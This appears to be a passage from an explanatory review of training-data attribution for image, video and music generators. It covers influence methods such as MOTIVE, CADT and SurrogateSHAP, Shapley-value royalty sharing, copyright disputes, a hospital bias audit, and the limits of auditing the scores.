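| Top 10% with the motion mask | 47.6 | 48.3 | 45.1 |

In all three models, training on the tenth of the clips that MOTIVE selected produced more movement than training on the full set. The clips in MOTIVE's top tenth contained only about 4% more movement than those in its bottom tenth, so it doesn't simply choose the clips with the most movement.

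More movement doesn't always make a video better, but people also preferred MOTIVE's results. Seventeen people compared videos for 50 prompts. They preferred MOTIVE's version to the original model's in 74% of comparisons and the original in 14%, with the rest tied. They also preferred MOTIVE to the version without the motion mask, but by a much smaller margin, 47% to 33%. The measured smoothness of movement hardly changed in the two Wan models.

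Fine-tuning on the selected clips tests whether they affect a model, although the paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs. The test concerns what a model could learn next. The queries came from another generator, Google's Veo 3, and the candidates were new clips for fine-tuning, so the scores can't explain how Wan originally learned to generate motion.

The rankings also suggest that some movements have more in common than others. Bouncing and floating shared about 45% of their top 100 clips, while free fall and stretching shared about 13%. The figures were similar in two separate collections. If the model learns bouncing and floating from the same clips, fine-tuning on one should improve the other. That would be easy to check, but so far the rankings are the only evidence for it.

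### When during generation does an example matter?

A single score doesn't show when an example's influence arises. Zhang and colleagues' method, CADT, keeps the noise levels separate. At each level $t$, it passes the same noisy picture through the network with two prompts, one that contains the factor of interest and one that replaces it, such as "red triangle" and "blue triangle". It then records the difference in the network's internal activity:

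$$R_t(x) = H(x_t, t, c) - H(x_t, t, c_{\text{ref}})$$

where $H$ is the activity in selected layers, $c$ is the original prompt and $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the altered one. CADT does this for the query and for every training image. It describes each by how strong the difference is and how it changes from one level to the next, then ranks the training images by how well their descriptions match the query's. On small photographs of animals and plants, using strength alone gave poor results, and adding the direction of change more than doubled the accuracy.

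For the red triangles and blue circles, the evidence that separated the right training pictures from the wrong ones was strongest between noise levels 300 and 100, for both colour and shape. This seems late, because Georgiev and colleagues found that their picture became a horse between levels 650 and 500. Both results can hold if the model settles a colour or shape much earlier, but the network's response to that feature is easiest to recognise once the picture is fairly clear.

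Zhang and colleagues also looked for differences that a single score doesn't show. They found 12 pairs of butterfly photographs in which both images had almost the same Concept-TRAK score for a query, but the contributions to the two scores came from different noise levels. The network's internal responses also differed more between the two photographs (a median distance of 0.66) than between two noisy versions of the same photograph (0.45). Any two photographs of butterflies will probably produce different responses, so this difference doesn't show that the two images influenced training in different ways.

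A retraining experiment used paintings in two styles, ukiyo-e and post-impressionism. Removing all the paintings in one style raised the denoising error more for that style than for the other, after accounting for the effect of removing the same number of random paintings. The increase varied across noise levels, which supports the idea that influence changes across diffusion timesteps. However, the experiment didn't involve CADT's ranking.

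In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the paintings that CADT ranked highest and retrained the models. The models' parameters moved further from their usual values than after random removal. However, the random removals kept the two styles in balance, and removing CADT's top-ranked paintings may not have, since CADT is very good at telling styles apart. The experiment also measured changes in the models' training and parameters, not in the pictures they generate. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing an image's description from their comparison is not the same as removing the image and retraining.

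### Dependence without resemblance in music

A music model can also depend on training recordings that its output doesn't resemble. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two music generators, MusicGen and InspireMusic, each in two sizes. These models generate music one token at a time rather than by removing noise, so the results may not carry over to diffusion models.

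Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 30,000 ten-second segments of music and generated 480 new pieces. They then split the standardised score of each segment $i$ for each piece $q$ into three parts:

$$z_{iq} = z_i^{\text{global}} + z_{i,c(q)}^{\text{group}} + z_{iq}^{\text{specific}}$$

The global part is the segment's average score over all the pieces. The group part is its average score over a cluster of pieces, $c(q)$, minus the global part, and the specific part is whatever remains. For example, if a segment scores 4 and 2 for two pieces in one cluster, and 1 and 1 for two pieces in another, its global score is 2. Its group scores are $+1$ and $-1$, and its specific scores are $+1$, $-1$, 0 and 0.

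Each cluster contains pieces with similar scores across the training segments, so the clusters show which pieces depend on the same data. They matched musical categories poorly. Two pieces in the same cluster had the same genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% for random clusters. The best match with any audio feature was 28%, compared with 12%. Some methods did more than twice as well as chance, so Han and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the clusters are unrelated to genre or sound. But resemblance clearly explains only part of what the pieces in a cluster have in common, and it is not known what explains the rest.

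Han and colleagues tested their rankings by fine-tuning the models again. For each part of the score, they removed the 3,000 highest-ranked segments and compared the result with removing 3,000 random ones. In every case, the pieces that should have been affected became less probable on average. When they removed the segments most specific to one prompt, the additional fall was between about 0.3% and 2.3% per token. These effects are small for a loss of 10% of the fine-tuning data, but they were in the predicted direction for all four models and both attribution methods tested.

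Even the specific part of a recording's score depends on how the pieces are grouped. With three of the methods, about half of the 50 segments with the highest specific scores changed when the researchers grouped the pieces by genre instead of by their scores.

### From data to mechanism

Finding the data behind a behaviour doesn't explain how the network produces it. Suppose retraining confirmed that a model can't draw red triangles without having seen red circles. We would know where it learned red, but not whether it represents colour separately from shape, which layers are involved or how it combines the two. Two networks could learn from the same pictures and combine them differently inside. MOTIVE can select clips that improve how a model generates bouncing, without showing whether the model has learned how objects fall or only what a bouncing ball looks like.

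The training data may not fully explain how these models behave. A ranking of training images can't reveal a preference that comes from the network's design, such as the preference for outlines that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found.

CADT gets closer to the mechanism because it records activity inside the network. But activity that accompanies the colour red doesn't necessarily produce it. One could test this by suppressing that activity while the model draws a red triangle and checking whether the triangle is still red. Zhang and colleagues changed the prompts and the training data, but didn't change the activity directly.

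## Can attribution settle disputes about copying, credit and payment?

Influence scores appeal to people outside research because they seem to offer a neutral way to settle disputes over copyright and royalties. These disputes involve four questions that people often run together:

1. Was the work in the training set?
2. Did it affect this output?
3. Is the output legally a copy of it?
4. What does the AI company owe the work's owner?

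An influence score directly addresses only the second question. It might serve as evidence on the third or be used to divide money under the fourth, but the answers to both also depend on law or contract. Liu and colleagues, who developed the TID method, warn that its scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation, and say people should weigh them alongside independent evidence.

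An influence score can't replace records in answering the first question, because one can compute a gradient for any image, including one the model never trained on. For the one-parameter model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a query at 5, the formula predicts that removing a 7 would raise the loss on the query by 1.5, although the training data contains no 7. Of the actual training values, only the 10 scores higher.

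Public datasets don't settle the first question either. The Atlantic built a search tool that lets musicians look up their names in datasets that companies could have used for training. A match shows only that a song was available, not that a particular AI company used it, a distinction that WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, raised in an interview about the tool.

### Access and similarity

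In the United States, a copyright owner who sues for infringement must show that the defendant copied the work. Direct evidence is rare, so courts usually infer copying from a resemblance that suggests it and from access, meaning that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work. The owner must also show substantial similarity, meaning that the new work contains enough of the original's protected expression. Copyright protects particular words, notes or shapes, but not ideas or a general style.

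Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". On this argument, if a model would have generated the same picture without a work, that work can't have been the picture's source. They present this as a problem for regulators, because a company could train on copyrighted art, sell substitutes for it and avoid liability by training on enough of it.

But access doesn't depend on effect. A songwriter who owned a record had access to it, even if he would have written the same tune without hearing it. Similarly, a work's presence in the training set shows that the developer had it, even if the model would have produced the same output without it.

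The counterfactual better fits a different defence, that the resemblance has some other cause. Dai suggested that a company in a legal dispute could remove a copyrighted image from the training data and show that the output stays the same. That would prove little if posters or parodies of the image remained in the data. Copying from a copy can still infringe, and British copyright law explicitly covers copying "directly or indirectly". This weakens the argument, which Yavuz considers, that a picture resembling a Hockney wouldn't infringe if Hockney's own files had never been in the data.

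Such evidence is also hard to get from existing models, because ablation works only on models built as ensembles and retraining a commercial model is very expensive. Gifford told MIT that companies would need to revise their models before they could show that outputs don't derive from individual people or items.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, instead takes the same results to mean that courts will need "other methods for assessing copying". He told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence, but he expects it to fail for the models of most interest. Courts could compare the two works, examine training records, or test how readily the model reproduces the work when prompted.

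Conversely, a work can influence an output that contains nothing copyright protects. A model might learn a painter's way of handling light and use it in pictures that copy none of the painter's compositions. Musicologize, a blog about music copyright, makes this objection to tools that pay people according to their estimated influence. The blog considers influence irrelevant to infringement, because a musician is liable only for protected expression that survives in the new work.

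*ARIA* (2026) breaks influence down into musical aspects, five for symbolic music and three for audio, to bring attribution closer to the legal question. This is more useful than a single score if the dispute is about a melody, for example. But someone still has to decide whether the melody is original enough for protection and whether the output takes too much of it.

### When the dispute is about training

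Many of the lawsuits concern the training itself. Yavuz points out that a company could show that an output is unattributable and still be liable for how it trained the model. Training involves copying the works before the model generates anything. Every image in a training set could have an influence close to zero even if the company had copied all of them unlawfully.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California in 2023. In August 2024 the judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed, including the claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their works. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training during the London trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", since it did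 not store or reproduce Getty's works.

Neither ruling depended on an estimate of which images influenced a particular output. The British case depended on where the training happened and what the model's weights contain. Leave-one-out influence is also a poor guide to what the weights contain, because a model can store information that it could also have learned from other images.

In the United States, companies can also argue that training is fair use, a defence that depends partly on whether the training harms the market for the original works. Gifford thinks unattributable outputs raise questions about fair use. But an illustrator can lose commissions to a model that would have been just as good without their drawings, so finding that those drawings had no individual influence doesn't rule out harm.

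### Dividing money between contributors

The law firm Venable (2026) cites a projection that generative AI could put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028, but warns against treating the figure as a definitive forecast. One response is to pay creators a share of the revenue from AI models. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes a system, modelled on YouTube's Content ID, that would divide the value of generated music among the training works that causally influenced it.

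If payment depended on leave-one-out influence, almost every contributor to a large model would get nothing because of attribution decay. Several researchers have therefore turned to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose a model earns 60 if it trains only on agency A's photographs, 40 if it trains only on agency B's, 80 if it trains on both, and nothing if it trains on neither.

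| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 20 |
| B, then A | 40 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 30 |

The two shares add up to the full 80. Leave-one-out would give each party the amount lost if it alone withdrew, 40 for A and 20 for B, leaving 20 unassigned.

For $n$ contributors, the Shapley value of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

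where $N$ is the set of all contributors, $S$ is any group that doesn't include $i$, $|S|$ is the size of that group, and $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained on the group's data.

If the two agencies instead had the same photographs, the model would earn 60 with either or both. Leave-one-out would give each agency nothing, while the Shapley value would give each 30. Under the Shapley value, ten such agencies would get 6 each. Redundant contributors therefore share the credit, but the Shapley value ignores who came first, so an illustrator with nine perfect imitators would get a tenth of the money, the same as each imitator.

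### Estimating Shapley values for diffusion models

An exact calculation requires training a separate model for every possible group of contributors. With 258 artists, that is more than $10^{77}$ models. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, sample a limited number of groups. (This is Chris Lin, not the Lin who led the work on DAS.) Instead of training a model from scratch for each group, they remove the smallest weights from the trained model and briefly fine-tune what is left on the group's data. For a model that generates small photographs, removing weights cut the parameters from 35.7 million to 19.8 million, and each group took 18 minutes, about a fifth of the time for full retraining.

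One study credited contributors for a property of the model's outputs as a whole. For 20 classes of small photographs, each treated as the work of one labeller, the property was the Inception score, which is high when a classifier recognises the generated images confidently and finds many different kinds. For 50 celebrities, it was the demographic diversity of the generated faces, and for 258 Post-Impressionist artists, it was a high percentile of a computer-predicted aesthetic score. When used to predict the results of training on random halves of the contributors, the estimated shares reached an LDS of 0.61, 0.26 and 0.61, compared with 0.08, 0.03 and −0.08 for TRAK.

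Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, avoid training new models altogether. To estimate what a model trained only on Van Gogh and Cézanne would be worth, they prompt the existing model for pictures by those two artists and measure the results. The method has three steps:

1. Choose several hundred groups of contributors. For each, generate images using only the group's prompts, in proportion to how often those prompts appear in the training data, and compute the measurement.
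2. Fit a set of decision trees that predict the measurement from the list of contributors in the group.
3. Calculate the Shapley values exactly from the trees.

For the Post-Impressionists, each group took 11 minutes instead of the 129 needed for fine-tuning. At that rate, the 700 groups in the experiment would take about five days on one machine instead of two months. The table compares the LDS for five measurements, again with half of the contributors in each test group:

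| Contributors and measurement | Leave-one-out | TRAK | Pruning and fine-tuning | SurrogateSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 photo classes, Inception score | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20 photo classes, FID | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.51 |
| 258 artists, average aesthetic score | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 100 fashion brands, diversity | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100 fashion brands, LPIPS | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

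FID measures how closely a set of generated images matches real ones. The 0.39 for artists is from the paper's results table, but the paper's text gives 0.44.

SurrogateSHAP was the most accurate in every row, but TRAK's low scores don't show that it fails to trace individual pictures. Lu and colleagues used TRAK's gradients of the denoising loss to predict properties such as beauty and variety, so a method that measures those properties has an advantage.

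The bigger concern is that SurrogateSHAP, in measuring contributions, assumes that the pictures a model generates under one artist's name would look much the same if other artists' works were missing. This was a reasonable approximation for the small photographs, where the error in the measurement was 7% of its range, compared with 5% between training runs with different seeds. For the fashion brands, the error was 27%, compared with 12% between training runs.

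Under that assumption, an artist gets credit for pictures whose prompts name the artist. If a model learned to paint water from Monet and used that ability in pictures attributed to someone else, Monet would get no credit for them. The method also needs prompts that clearly identify each contributor, and most web images don't come with such captions.

### What the shares depend on

Someone has to decide what payment should reward. The artists who contributed most to aesthetic scores had vivid paintings in one study and warm, atmospheric ones in the other. The celebrities who contributed most to diversity tended to come from less common demographic groups. None of these measures is the correct basis for payment, and each favours different people. Lu and colleagues warn that companies that use quality scores alone to decide which data to keep may discard data representing minority groups or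 marginalised styles.

Even similar measurements can give very different results. The pruning method scored 0.61 for the Post-Impressionists in 2024 but 0.19 in the 2026 comparison. The later study used the average aesthetic score instead of a high percentile, fine-tuned all the model's weights, and named the artists in its prompts.

Some contributors may reduce the measured value. When Lu and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 20% of artists, the average aesthetic score rose by 3.6%. A Shapley value can be negative, but a royalty scheme could not realistically charge artists whose values are below zero. If it pays them nothing, the other shares add up to more than the total.

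The shares also depend on which model is fine-tuned. Both studies of artists began with Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a vast number of images, and divided credit only for what fine-tuning added. When Lin and colleagues removed the top 40% of artists, the aesthetic score fell by just 1.9%. Most of what made the pictures attractive probably came from the original training data, whose owners weren't among the contributors considered for credit.

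Payments also depend on which unit is credited. *Man in Prayer* is by either Campin or van der Weyden, so paying by artist requires deciding which of them painted it. People can also increase their share by registering as more than one unit. Suppose agencies A and B have the same photographs and receive 30 each. If B registers a second company with another copy of the collection, the 60 is split equally three ways, so A gets 20 and B gets 40 without having added any new photographs.

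### An audit of ten hospitals

Shapley values are easier to justify when there are few contributors and it is clear what should be measured. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images of skin lesions from ten hospitals, then checked whether melanoma was correlated with the patient's sex in the generated images. They ran one classifier for sex and another for melanoma on these images and found a correlation of 0.21 between the results, which ideally would have been close to zero.

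SurrogateSHAP attributed most of the correlation between sex and melanoma to Hospital 7. Many of that hospital's images contained hair, which is associated with male patients, and dark pigmentation, which is associated with melanoma. When the team retrained the model without Hospital 7's images, the correlation fell to 0.0005. A simpler approach, removing the hospital whose records linked sex and melanoma most strongly, only reduced it to 0.11.

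This is good evidence that the method found a real source of the problem, because the team checked the answer by retraining. (The reported p-value of 0.0004 for the final correlation must be a mistake, since a correlation that small would be significant only with tens of millions of images.) But with ten hospitals, the team could also have trained ten models, each leaving out a different hospital. The paper doesn't report this comparison, so the audit doesn't show that Shapley values were necessary.

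Attribution also doesn't need to be as accurate for an audit as for a payment scheme. In an audit, it only has to identify a hospital worth investigating, because someone can then look at the images and retrain the model. Dividing royalties requires every share to be roughly the right size, including the many small ones that nobody will check.

### Recording sources instead of estimating them

A system can sometimes log the music it uses to generate a particular output. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) distinguishes this input-based attribution from influence estimates and similarity searches. If a user uploads a song and asks for a variation on it, the log shows which song the system used, so no estimate is needed.

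*Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) makes a similar case for systems that retrieve documents before answering, since these can link their claims to the documents. Hardinges and Bejan use "attribution" to mean connecting an output with its sources, not a legal duty. They cite a study in which over 30% of responses from leading search-enabled language models gave no attribution.

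A log covers only what the system received at the time, so it leaves out what the model learned in training. For training data, *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* suggests that companies could disclose the works they used and consider compensation for that use separately. A flat licence fee would fit this approach, because it pays for permission to train on a work and doesn't depend on how much the work affected any output.

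### Who can compute and check the scores?

Calculating influence scores requires the model's weights and training data, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may be unavailable for deployed models. Usually, then, only the model's developer can calculate a score, and the developer has the most to lose if it is high.

People without access to the model have to rely on similarity between recordings. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025) warns that the results depend on the network used for the comparison, which may not represent music in the same way as the generator. Complete Music Update (2026), a trade publication, describes a method researched at Sony that would use the model when its developer cooperates and compare recordings when it doesn't. A royalty statement would have to specify which kind of evidence it relies on. The publication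 also says there is a large gap between the press coverage and what the research demonstrates.

Disclosure rules only help establish what was in the training set. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not for individual works, so nobody could compute an influence score from the summary. An illustrator might learn that a company collected images from a site that hosts their portfolio, but not whether the company used a particular drawing.

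An auditor with full access could repeat the calculation and retrain a few smaller models to check it. The auditor could also fine-tune a model on known sources and test whether the attribution method finds them. *TrueMuse* (2026) uses such tests for music and reports that finding the sources is still difficult and that success varies considerably between generators and between musical attributes.

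*ARIA* includes checks that need only the table of scores. One check detects methods that return nearly the same tracks whatever the query, as some did for an audio model. Payments based on such a method might go to the same few musicians for every song. On a small model for which retraining results were available, the checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did. This is encouraging, though a random order would match one time in 24.

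Even when the calculation is correct, a developer can manipulate the result by choosing the measurement, the amount of damping and the units after seeing which combination gives the lowest payments. It could also commission imitations of an expensive artist's work and add them to the training set, which would reduce the artist's credit under both leave-one-out and the Shapley value. A contract could fix the method, measurement and units before training begins, but it would also need rules on duplicates and imitations, and someone with access to the training data to enforce them.
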